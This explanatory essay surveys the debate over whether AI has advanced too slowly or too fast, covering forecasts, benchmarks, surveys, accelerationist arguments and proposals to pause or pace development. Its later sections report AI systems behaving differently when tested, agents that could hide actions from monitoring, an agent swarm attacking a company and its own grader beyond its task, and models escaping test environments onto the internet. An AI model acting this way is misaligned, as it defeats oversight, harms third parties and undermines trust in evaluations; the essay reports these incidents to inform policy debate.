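# Has AI development been too slow or too fast? The competing views on its pace

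## What "too slow" and "too fast" are measured against

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems to do work that people do with their minds, such as writing, programming or diagnosing illness. People have argued about its pace for almost as long as it has existed. Some think AI arrived later than it could have, and that people have died and the world is poorer as a result. Others think it is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, and in 2026 the heads of some of the companies that build the most capable systems joined them in calling for a slower pace. The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because "slow" and "fast" are comparisons, and people on both sides tend not to say what they are comparing AI's pace with.

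The complaint that AI progressed too slowly can mean that progress was slower than was possible or that it was slower than was desirable, and people often confuse the two. Either can be true without the other. A driver doing 50 kilometres an hour on an icy road may be going too fast even though the car could go faster, and an ambulance at top speed may still arrive too late.

Suppose that more money for neural networks (the technique behind today's chatbots) in 1990 would have produced those chatbots by 2010. Progress was then slower than it could have been, but there would be no need to regret that if researchers in 2010 would have had no idea how to keep such systems under control. Or suppose that nothing could have made AI arrive any sooner. The parents of a child who died of a disease that AI later helps to cure could still reasonably wish it had come earlier.

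### Three yardsticks

Most claims about the pace of AI development are based on one of three standards. Past forecasts are the easiest to apply because anyone can check whether the event came before or after the predicted date.

Technical possibility is the fastest pace that the knowledge, money and computing power of the time would have allowed. Claims about that pace are counterfactual, meaning they describe what would have happened if some past choice or condition had been different, for example if funders had not lost interest in the field during the AI winters. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so these claims must rest on argument and indirect evidence.

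The best pace is the one at which the benefits of having AI earlier most outweigh the harms. Much of the expected benefit and harm would come from systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of it. Many who want slower progress fear that superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The same systems might also end illness and poverty, which is why many others want faster progress.

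The best pace may be faster than any that was possible, as with the ambulance. In that case people have reason to grieve the delay, but nobody is to blame for it. Anyone who blames a past decision for holding AI back has to show both that AI could have come sooner and that this would have been better.

### Forecasts that missed

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machines were still far from this in 1985, so AI is four decades late by Simon's forecast.

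Recent forecasters, by contrast, have more often underestimated progress. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, most of whom claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, to predict where the field would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later compared their forecasts with the results. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, the best score at the time of the forecast was 35%. The median forecaster expected it to reach 62%, and it reached 82%. The group also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, but they were earning $30.4 billion. Progress was slower than the group expected on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, where it forecast a top score of 88% and the best system scored 80.9%.

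The answer also depends on which forecast is used. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. In the team's next survey, in December 2024, the year was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. By this measure, AI has been running ahead of expectations since 2022. But when the team asked other respondents in 2023 about the automation of every *occupation*, instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about seventy years between two such similar questions, but suspected that much of it came from the wording.

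Differing definitions of AGI cause a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the institute's median expert expects it in 2050. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a looser definition, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists.

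When a forecast fails, even one with a clear definition and a firm date, the failure doesn't show whether a different pace was possible or would have been better. Simon may have underrated the difficulty, so that no effort could have met his deadline, or the field may have neglected a route that would have worked. His forecast would have failed either way, and its failure isn't evidence about whether the world of 1985 would have been better off with machines that could do every job. Similarly, the hacking scores beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust the forecasters' model of AI but not, by itself, a reason to think the progress was unwise. If a forecaster backs a date with a costed plan, the plan is evidence about what was possible, but the date adds no further evidence.

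### Capability and adoption

A second ambiguity is whether "AI" refers to capability progress or adoption. Capability progress is improvement in what the best AI systems can do. The frontier consists of the most capable systems at a given time and the work to surpass them. Adoption is the spread of existing systems into work, science, medicine and daily life, and it can lag far behind the frontier. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could go on using ChatGPT as they do today, and businesses would keep finding new uses for it. A person can therefore consistently want slower progress at the frontier and faster adoption. Even specialists can easily lose this distinction. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but still wondered whether some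 of those who gave very late dates for the automation of occupations had been thinking of adoption.

Capability progress is the easier of the two to chart, and by most measures it has sped up. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature. The research group METR uses a more intuitive measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, estimates that the horizon of recent models doubles about every 3.5 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Both measures have limits. An index point doesn't correspond to anything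 outside the index. METR's tasks are all in coding, where AI companies concentrate their efforts, and they are now too short to measure the best models well. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated indirectly that Anthropic's Claude Mythos would have a horizon of around 40 hours, while the longest task in the suite takes 30. He also expected a horizon of about 6 hours at a stricter standard of 80% success, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures it checked, but it couldn't settle on a rate because too many different curves fitted the data.

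Test scores may also overstate the systems' abilities, so figures from actual work are a useful check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) succeeded at 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and at 46% in October. These are OpenAI's own estimates about its staff's work, and they vary widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

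In the newest estimate of the pace, published in November 2026, METR judged that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evidence depends on models Anthropic has not released. Someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the pace has hardly changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might limit further acceleration, so outsiders cannot check the part that matters most for the next year.

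The estimate surprised even forecasters known for expecting fast progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the share of the acceleration due to AI itself "very unexpected". The most bullish of them had put the chance of fully automated AI research before 2029 at 50%. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the field. That forecast has yet to be fulfilled, so a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute is a firmer case. In April and May 2026, the median expert on its panel expected the best horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Mythos measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes came out on 8 May, before the survey closed.

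### How opinion divides

None of these measurements shows whether the pace is good. A common way to judge that is to ask people, and the best-known survey of researchers is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In October 2023, the group contacted researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. A random subset of 675 answered a question about which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". Of these, 4.8% chose "much slower", 29.9% "somewhat slower", 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster". In total, 38.4% preferred faster progress and 34.7% preferred slower progress.

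Those answers date from the year GPT-4 was released. AI Impacts repeated the question in a survey it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio reports that 34% wanted faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress, with "much slower" up from 5% to 9%. The drop in support for faster progress could be chance, since a sample of 675 has a margin of error of nearly four points either way. The growth of the "much slower" group looks more solid, though the group is still a small minority. The survey had a 10% response rate, with 1,580 people left after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. It probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, who publish less than they used to. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when they were published, and they predate the events of 2026.

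The only current figure comes from a Cybernews sample of 103 people. Playtech reports that almost 40% of them wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed. Even if the sample were random, the true share could be ten points higher or lower.

The American public leans much further to one side. In a September 2026 poll of US adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% said that AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Another October poll found more mixed views of AI, though it did not cover pace. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports that 57% of Americans think AI is bad for society, while 50% think it is good for them personally, based on a survey of Ipsos's online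 panel for ABC News and the Washington Post.

The public's 64% and the researchers' 34% come from different questions, so they don't show that the public is twice as worried. AI Impacts named an aim, humanity's future, and told respondents to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally". That assumption removes the worry that a cautious developer or country would fall behind, so respondents who chose "slower" were judging the best pace, not supporting any policy on offer. The AP-NORC options name no aim. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, the centre's own account of the poll, describes its subject as development in the United States, whereas the researchers had the whole world to consider. One of the people Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, a truck driver in Minnesota, worries about self-driving trucks on his motorway, which is a concern about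 AI's adoption rather than its development.

A question's wording can also make people seem to agree more than they do. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating *or* slowing AI. That total includes people who want rules but are content with the speed. The meaning of "current speed" can also change between surveys. A researcher who chose it in both 2023 and 2024 may have endorsed two different speeds, since frontier AI began to improve faster in between.

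Who answers can also skew these surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists as one known weakness that researchers who are optimistic about their field are over-represented. AI Impacts checked one possible distortion and found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to take part, but that seniority made little difference to how people rated the risk of an extremely bad outcome.

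The surveys can show how a given group judged the matter at a given time and where its members disagreed. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 68.3% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. About 70% of the researchers wanted society to give more priority to safety research. Many of those who wanted faster progress must therefore have wanted it despite accepting a real risk of catastrophe.

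Some of them may think that the danger would be the same at any speed. Others may differ from their colleagues about whose interests count. Moral philosophers distinguish two views on this question. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now, or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. On this view, delay clearly harms some people alive today, who will die before the benefits reach them, and the generations that extinction would prevent are not counted. The impersonal view also counts possible future people, whose existence depends on the choice. The loss from an existential catastrophe then includes every life that might have followed as well as the present ones, so even a small reduction in its probability can outweigh the harm of years of delay.

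## The case that AI came too slowly

About 150,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and the effects of ageing that better medicine might one day treat. The case for faster AI starts from these deaths and has four premises:

1. AI well beyond today's would prevent a large share of deaths and make most people much richer.
2. Each year without it forgoes a year of those gains, and nothing can make that up to the people who die in the meantime.
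3. People could have avoided part of the delay, and can avoid more of it now.
4. People overestimated the harms of faster progress.

If all four hold, AI's pace was too slow and still is.

These are mostly empirical claims, though saying that people "overestimated" a harm can also involve a moral judgement about how much risk is worth running. The conclusion also needs a moral premise, which supporters of speed often leave unstated: when choosing a policy, a death that AI would have prevented counts as much as a death that AI causes. The premise about avoidable delay covers both the past and the present, and a person can accept it for one but not the other. Someone who doubts that any amount of money would have produced chatbots by 2010 can still want governments not to interfere now.

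### Andreessen's argument from growth

The best-known statement of the case is Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He argues that economic growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain it, because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited. He calls AI a "universal problem solver", so slowing it down also slows progress on other problems. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he writes, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder".

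His examples of preventable deaths are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Preventing them requires different systems. A car can avoid crashes without being able to design a vaccine, so slowing the most advanced AI would not delay all three equally. The larger hope is that AI will do the work of medical researchers. A company with one such system could run many copies of it, and research that would otherwise take generations might take years, although trials, factories and hospitals could still delay the results. Many people who want slower progress share this hope of enormous benefits but think the risk is still too high.

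Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, while the rest goes to everyone else. If the same held for AI, a delay that cost AI companies $1 billion would cost the rest of society about $49 billion, so the case for speed can't be dismissed as investors protecting their returns. But Nordhaus's figure only measures how inventors and the public divide the gains, not how large AI's gains would be or whether its harms would exceed them.

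Andreessen's example of avoidable delay is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and the United States never built them. This is a good example of a society turning down a technology it already had, but it is weaker evidence about AI, which nobody knew how to build for decades. Whether the field wasted those decades is a separate historical dispute.

The manifesto drew attention partly because of who wrote it. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described Andreessen as someone who often voices what other technologists and investors think, and noted that he was about to appear at an AI forum run by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Andreessen's firm was still promoting the manifesto on 1 January 2026, when it reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with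 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023).

In a critical reply, Fortune (2023) reasonably asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives that AI might end. "Any deceleration" could mean anything from delaying a cancer-screening tool to limiting the training of the largest general models, and few people who support such a limit want to delay medical tools.

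### Arguments for speed that do not depend on saving lives

Andreessen also endorses accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". An online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, had taken up the idea in 2022. Its name is a play on effective altruism, a movement to do good by careful reasoning. Many effective altruists worry about AI. The best-known founder of e/acc posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in 2023 as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The founders argue from physics that systems that capture and use more energy tend to spread, and that people should help intelligence and markets grow because they are the latest such systems.

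Andreessen's argument differs from that of the founders of e/acc, who profess no special loyalty to biological life and so need not regret a future in which machines replace people. Andreessen insists that the machines "work for us" and hopes for a human population of 50 billion or more. This hope gives him a reason for caution that the founders lack, because extinction would kill the 8 billion people alive now and also prevent the larger population he wants.

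Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, held versions of both arguments when he was young. In November 1996, aged 17, he announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" in *Sites*, a short mailing-list post (Yudkowsky, 1996). He used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of minds smarter than human ones, and he summed up the essay's advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The surviving text is a later revision, and a commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version older than 2000. In the revision, Yudkowsky declares that he has had enough of a planet on which 150,000 people die every day. The 1996 announcement doesn't mention these deaths, so he may have added that passage later.

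Ten days after the announcement, Yudkowsky (1996) calculated when the Singularity would come in *Nanotechnology*, a letter about building machines from individual atoms. He assumed that computing power doubles every eighteen months, that the human brain performs about 10^17 operations a second and that the computers of 1996 managed 10^12. Closing that gap of 100,000 times would take about 17 doublings, or 25 years. After that, he reasoned, computers would do the research themselves and work faster with each doubling. The next doubling would take eighteen months, the one after it nine, then four and a half, and the whole infinite series would add up to three years, which gave a date of about 2025. He admitted that the arguments were "totally implausible", since they were too optimistic in some ways and too pessimistic in others. The essay itself gave 2021 and then added, "But personally, I'd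 like to do it sooner", according to a blog post that quotes it, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005).

His reasons over the next few years had little to do with medicine. Yudkowsky (1998) accepted in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that superintelligent machines might take humanity apart for its atoms. He wrote that his commitment would hardly change whether the probability of such outcomes was 0% or 90%. He reasoned that humanity would die out sooner or later anyway, and might as well do so giving birth to something greater. This argument is close to the e/acc position, and because it already accepts extinction, the risk of extinction is no objection to it.

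A year later, Yudkowsky (1999) made a more practical argument in *The Plan to Singularity*, which set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for an AI that could improve itself. He feared that nanotechnology would soon give armies the means to destroy humanity, and he wanted a superintelligence in place first to prevent it. He saw speed as a safety measure, as do people today who want the United States to reach powerful AI before China. The argument fails if the AI is as dangerous as the technology it is meant to protect against.

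In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and concluded that they would have killed him and everyone else if they had been coherent enough to build. He had known for some time that an AI's goals could go wrong, and had even constructed careful arguments for tolerating the risk, but he had never believed on a gut level that the project could fail. On his personal website, he now describes everything he produced up to 2002 as "completely obsolete".

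Yudkowsky's change of mind shows how much the case for speed depends on the last of the four premises. He continued to believe that superintelligence could bring enormous benefits, but raising his estimate of the danger was enough to turn him from one of the most impatient people in the field into one of the most cautious. The change is not evidence that his later view is correct, and he was very confident in his earlier view too.

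### GPT-2 and the charge of false alarm

Rough arithmetic shows that the case for speed depends on the risk of extinction being small, or much the same at any pace. About 55 million people die each year. About 8 billion are alive, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Even if AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would prevent more expected deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk of extinction by one point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out this kind of trade-off in much more detail.

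Some people who think AI came too slowly consider its risks small, partly because earlier warnings came to nothing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", a deliberate slowdown to give safety work time to keep up. James Czerniawski, head of emerging technology policy at the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, replied in the conservative outlet The Blaze. He noted that Amodei was research director at OpenAI in 2019, when the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of fake news, impersonation and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive and, as Czerniawski wrote, it "didn't destroy civilization".

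In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage of text in a fairly convincing style. The company published a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and held back the full version with 1.5 billion, along with the training data and code. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two young computer scientists had already published their own copy of the full model in August, at an estimated computing cost of about $50,000.

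The absence of harm is only weak evidence against OpenAI's fears. Suppose OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at 10%. If that figure was right, there would still be no serious misuse nine times out of ten. An observer who began evenly split between "10%" and "no risk" should, after seeing no harm, still give the 10% figure a 47% chance of being right. After ten such warnings with no harm, that would fall to 26%. Czerniawski names only one failed warning, though he is right that a long record of them should make people more sceptical.

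OpenAI's caution is a weak explanation for why nothing happened, because anyone could download the full model from November 2019 and no wave of abuse followed. OpenAI probably overestimated the danger of this model. By Czerniawski's own account, though, it was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. It was not predicting the end of civilisation, and machine-written spam did become common once better models arrived.

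Whether the decision was wrong also depends on how much harm the delay did. For nine months, researchers had only smaller versions of GPT-2, a model that was mostly good for writing odd stories. It's hard to see that anyone lost much because of this, let alone that any patient died. When a precaution does so little harm, it can be sensible even if the danger is unlikely. Slowing all frontier AI development today could do far more harm, so GPT-2 is a poor guide to whether that would be worthwhile.

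### Opposition to pacing in the United States

The rest of Czerniawski's argument in The Blaze mostly concerns competition and free speech rather than lost lives. He argues that Amodei's plan would protect established companies, since large firms can more easily afford to comply with rules than newcomers can and have more influence over them. He also objects to the international part of the plan, which begins with outside evaluators, moves on to coordination among companies in democracies and ends with agreements that include China. He notes that European governments already regulate what people may publish online, and he fears that an international body for AI would bring similar limits on speech to America.

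Czerniawski accepts that AI poses real risks. In 2026 OpenAI's systems broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached the internet from badly configured test environments. Czerniawski thinks developers should respond by isolating tests properly, restricting access, monitoring their models more closely and training them to respect limits even when other safeguards fail. He thinks governments should hold companies responsible for concrete failures like these, but should not restrict everyone because a committee fears what someone might build one day. This is a reasonable answer to flaws that engineers can find and fix in time, but it would not help with a failure that left nobody to learn from it, which is what advocates of pacing worry about most.

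The Trump administration had taken a similar position well before Amodei made his proposal. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed federal agencies to find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI. Officials presented the plan mainly as a way to win a race against other countries.

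People can oppose a government-enforced slowdown without thinking that AI is moving too slowly. Czerniawski concludes in The Blaze that Amodei is free to slow down if he wants to, while everyone else should keep building. Someone could agree with all of that and still think the current speed is about right, or even a little too fast. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans think AI is moving too slowly, so most opponents of pacing who need votes have good reason to talk about freedom and competition instead.

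### Is slowing a cure the same as killing?

Andreessen's use of the word "murder" is open to a moral objection that doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Most people, and most legal systems, distinguish between killing someone and failing to save them. A factory that releases a carcinogen harms the people who get cancer from it, but a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure does not harm the patients she would have saved by staying.

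Anyone who calls slow progress killing has to assume a baseline against which the patients have been made worse off. If that baseline is the fastest possible AI progress, then everyone who has spent money or effort on something else shares the blame, including Andreessen for each investment he made outside AI. Compared with the patients' present condition, however, slower progress leaves them as ill as they already were.

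Supporters of speed have a good reply when a government forces a slowdown. A state that forbids a company to develop a medical technology is more like a gunman who keeps a surgeon from operating while the patient dies than like a scientist who retires, and most people would say that the gunman had harmed the patient. This reply doesn't apply to a company that slows its own work, or to the funders who lost interest in AI decades ago, so even if past neglect led to deaths, "murder" is the wrong word for it. The comparison also assumes that the operation endangers nobody else. If the surgeon's equipment might blow up the hospital, stopping him could be right.

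Another reply is that the patient is dead whatever the death is called, so a government choosing between policies should count the lives lost under each. This seems right to me as a rule for public policy, and it is all that the practical case for speed requires. But a government that counts the deaths AI would have prevented must also count the deaths AI might cause, including unintended ones, and the claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" leaves these out.

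### Would superintelligence kill the patients it is meant to save?

Yudkowsky still accepts the moral premise of his younger self's argument but now disputes its empirical premises. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he and Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), agree that people would die if a safe superintelligence were delayed. But they expect a superintelligence built with anything like today's knowledge to kill everyone. On that view, the people it was supposed to save would die too, so even someone who cared only about the sick and dying should want to wait.

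How strong this reply is depends on the likelihood of catastrophe. If superintelligence were almost certain to kill everyone, rushing would save nobody. If the risk were 10%, a patient with a year to live might reasonably take the gamble, because a 90% chance of a cure is better than near-certain death. A healthy twenty-year-old would be risking sixty years of life for a cure that might well arrive in time anyway. So at moderate levels of risk, the old and ill can have a reason to want speed that the young and healthy don't have.

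Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that cures can come without superintelligence. Gene therapy and cancer vaccines can advance without it, and AI built for narrow medical purposes can speed them up. This is the best part of their reply, because it separates most of the foreseeable medical benefit from the systems they fear. Supporters of speed can answer that the largest gains would come from general systems able to do all of a researcher's work, and that narrow tools cannot replace such systems. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the benefit a ban on superintelligence would sacrifice. Narrow tools can be dangerous too, since a system that is very good at designing vaccines might also help someone design a virus.

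For patients who can't wait, they recommend brain preservation, storing a person's brain after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. They say this offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence would. That may be true if the superintelligence is nearly certain to kill people. But doctors have never revived anyone this way, and a patient who thinks the AI will probably be safe has little reason to prefer preservation.

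Their last objection is that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying, or their families, whether they would accept severe danger to those families for the chance of a cure. A supporter of speed could answer that nobody has asked patients whether they are willing to wait. The two failures to ask are equally serious only if withholding a possible cure from people is as bad as exposing them to a new danger. Anyone who distinguishes between harming people and failing to help them will think that exposing them to danger needs their consent more than withholding a cure does.

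## The case that AI is advancing too fast

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants Anthropic and its rivals to improve their models more slowly, even though he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and that his father died of a disease doctors learned to cure a few years later.

He and people who would go much further share the basic argument that AI systems' abilities are growing faster than people's ability to understand, secure and govern them. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but a very powerful AI might cause accidents that nobody could undo. On this view, slowing down is worth the benefits lost in the meantime because it would give safety work time to catch up. That assumes people would use the extra time well, which is also disputed.

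Recent events support the claim that people are falling behind. Rodriguez reports that Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, recognized about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Security has lagged too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the pace of government to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In four years, Amodei writes, AI models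 went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law.

These examples show a gap between capability and control, but not how fast it is growing. There is no common scale for comparing the two, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that even capability has become harder to track.

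### A neglected option

For years, people who feared that AI might cause human extinction seldom proposed slowing it down. Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, thought this was a mistake, and in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) she described a double standard. People in AI safety had spent more than a decade trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, which they accepted was wildly ambitious, yet they dismissed the idea of persuading people not to build dangerous AI as too ambitious. Grace had no strong view on whether any particular slowdown was right, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that people should think hard before ruling it out.

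Some of the resistance to slowing AI came from a belief that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Grace replies that societies often do, and gives human cloning, nuclear energy and geoengineering as examples. Early researchers in genetic engineering also organised a moratorium on their own work. Useful inventions can go undeveloped even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. Grace also suspects that people treat a delay as worthless if it can't last forever.

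Her examples show that restraint is possible, but some support Andreessen's argument equally well. One is the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

### A halt or a pause

Yudkowsky and Soares propose the strictest limits. They argue that developers grow modern AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system will end up pursuing. In their view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals could defeat any attempt to correct it, so there would be no second try. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for an international treaty to monitor AI chips wherever more than a handful are in one place, and they suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024.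 The treaty would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI methods. Governments would use force to uphold it if necessary, including by destroying an illegal data centre.

They set no date for ending the halt. Work on superintelligence could resume only once people understood it well enough to get it right the first time, and one of their hopes is that science will find ways to make people more intelligent first. This condition is hard to meet and perhaps impossible to verify, but it follows from their view that the first failure would kill everyone.

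In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. It argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to agree on safety protocols that outsiders would audit, and training could resume once systems that followed the protocols were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 30,000 people signed, but no major developer paused. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought six months was far too short.

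The letter called for a pause of at least six months, but it also required that large models be shown to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Nobody knew how to show that then, and nobody knows now, so a developer who took the condition literally might still not have resumed work. The proposal was therefore more demanding than the six-month minimum suggested.

### Pacing

Most of the recent calls are for pacing AI development, not halting it. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI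 both endorsed the statement. It sets no condition for resuming because it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet; the signatories wanted the tools to exist before they were needed.

Amodei went further in his September essay, although he had previously dismissed a substantial slowdown as untenable. He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense". He argues that the models of the time could do so little on their own that studying them to prevent deception or cyberattacks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about laboratory research, but the 2023 signatories also wanted time to set up auditors and regulators, which did not require a more capable model.

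Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He fears that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other is an attack on Hugging Face in July, which a swarm of agents carried out during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. Nobody had asked them to attack the company, and doing so had nothing to do with their task. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Amodei writes that some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and that the swarm tried to break into the system grading it. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could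 take over many of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That forecast is a judgement, and he offers no calculation to support it. The incident shows that safeguards failed at one level of capability, which is a reason to repair them. It is a reason to slow down only if the next level arrives before the repairs are finished. A later incident at OpenAI gives some support to the argument for slowing down. In September, two months after the attack, another of the company's research models used a configuration error to get onto the internet.

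Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this would need government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
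3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*The problem with slowing down AI*, in The Times of Israel, reports that Amodei ranks the possible global agreements by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons, followed by testing models before release, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and, hardest of all, a limit on the overall pace. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed to match the first step and wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

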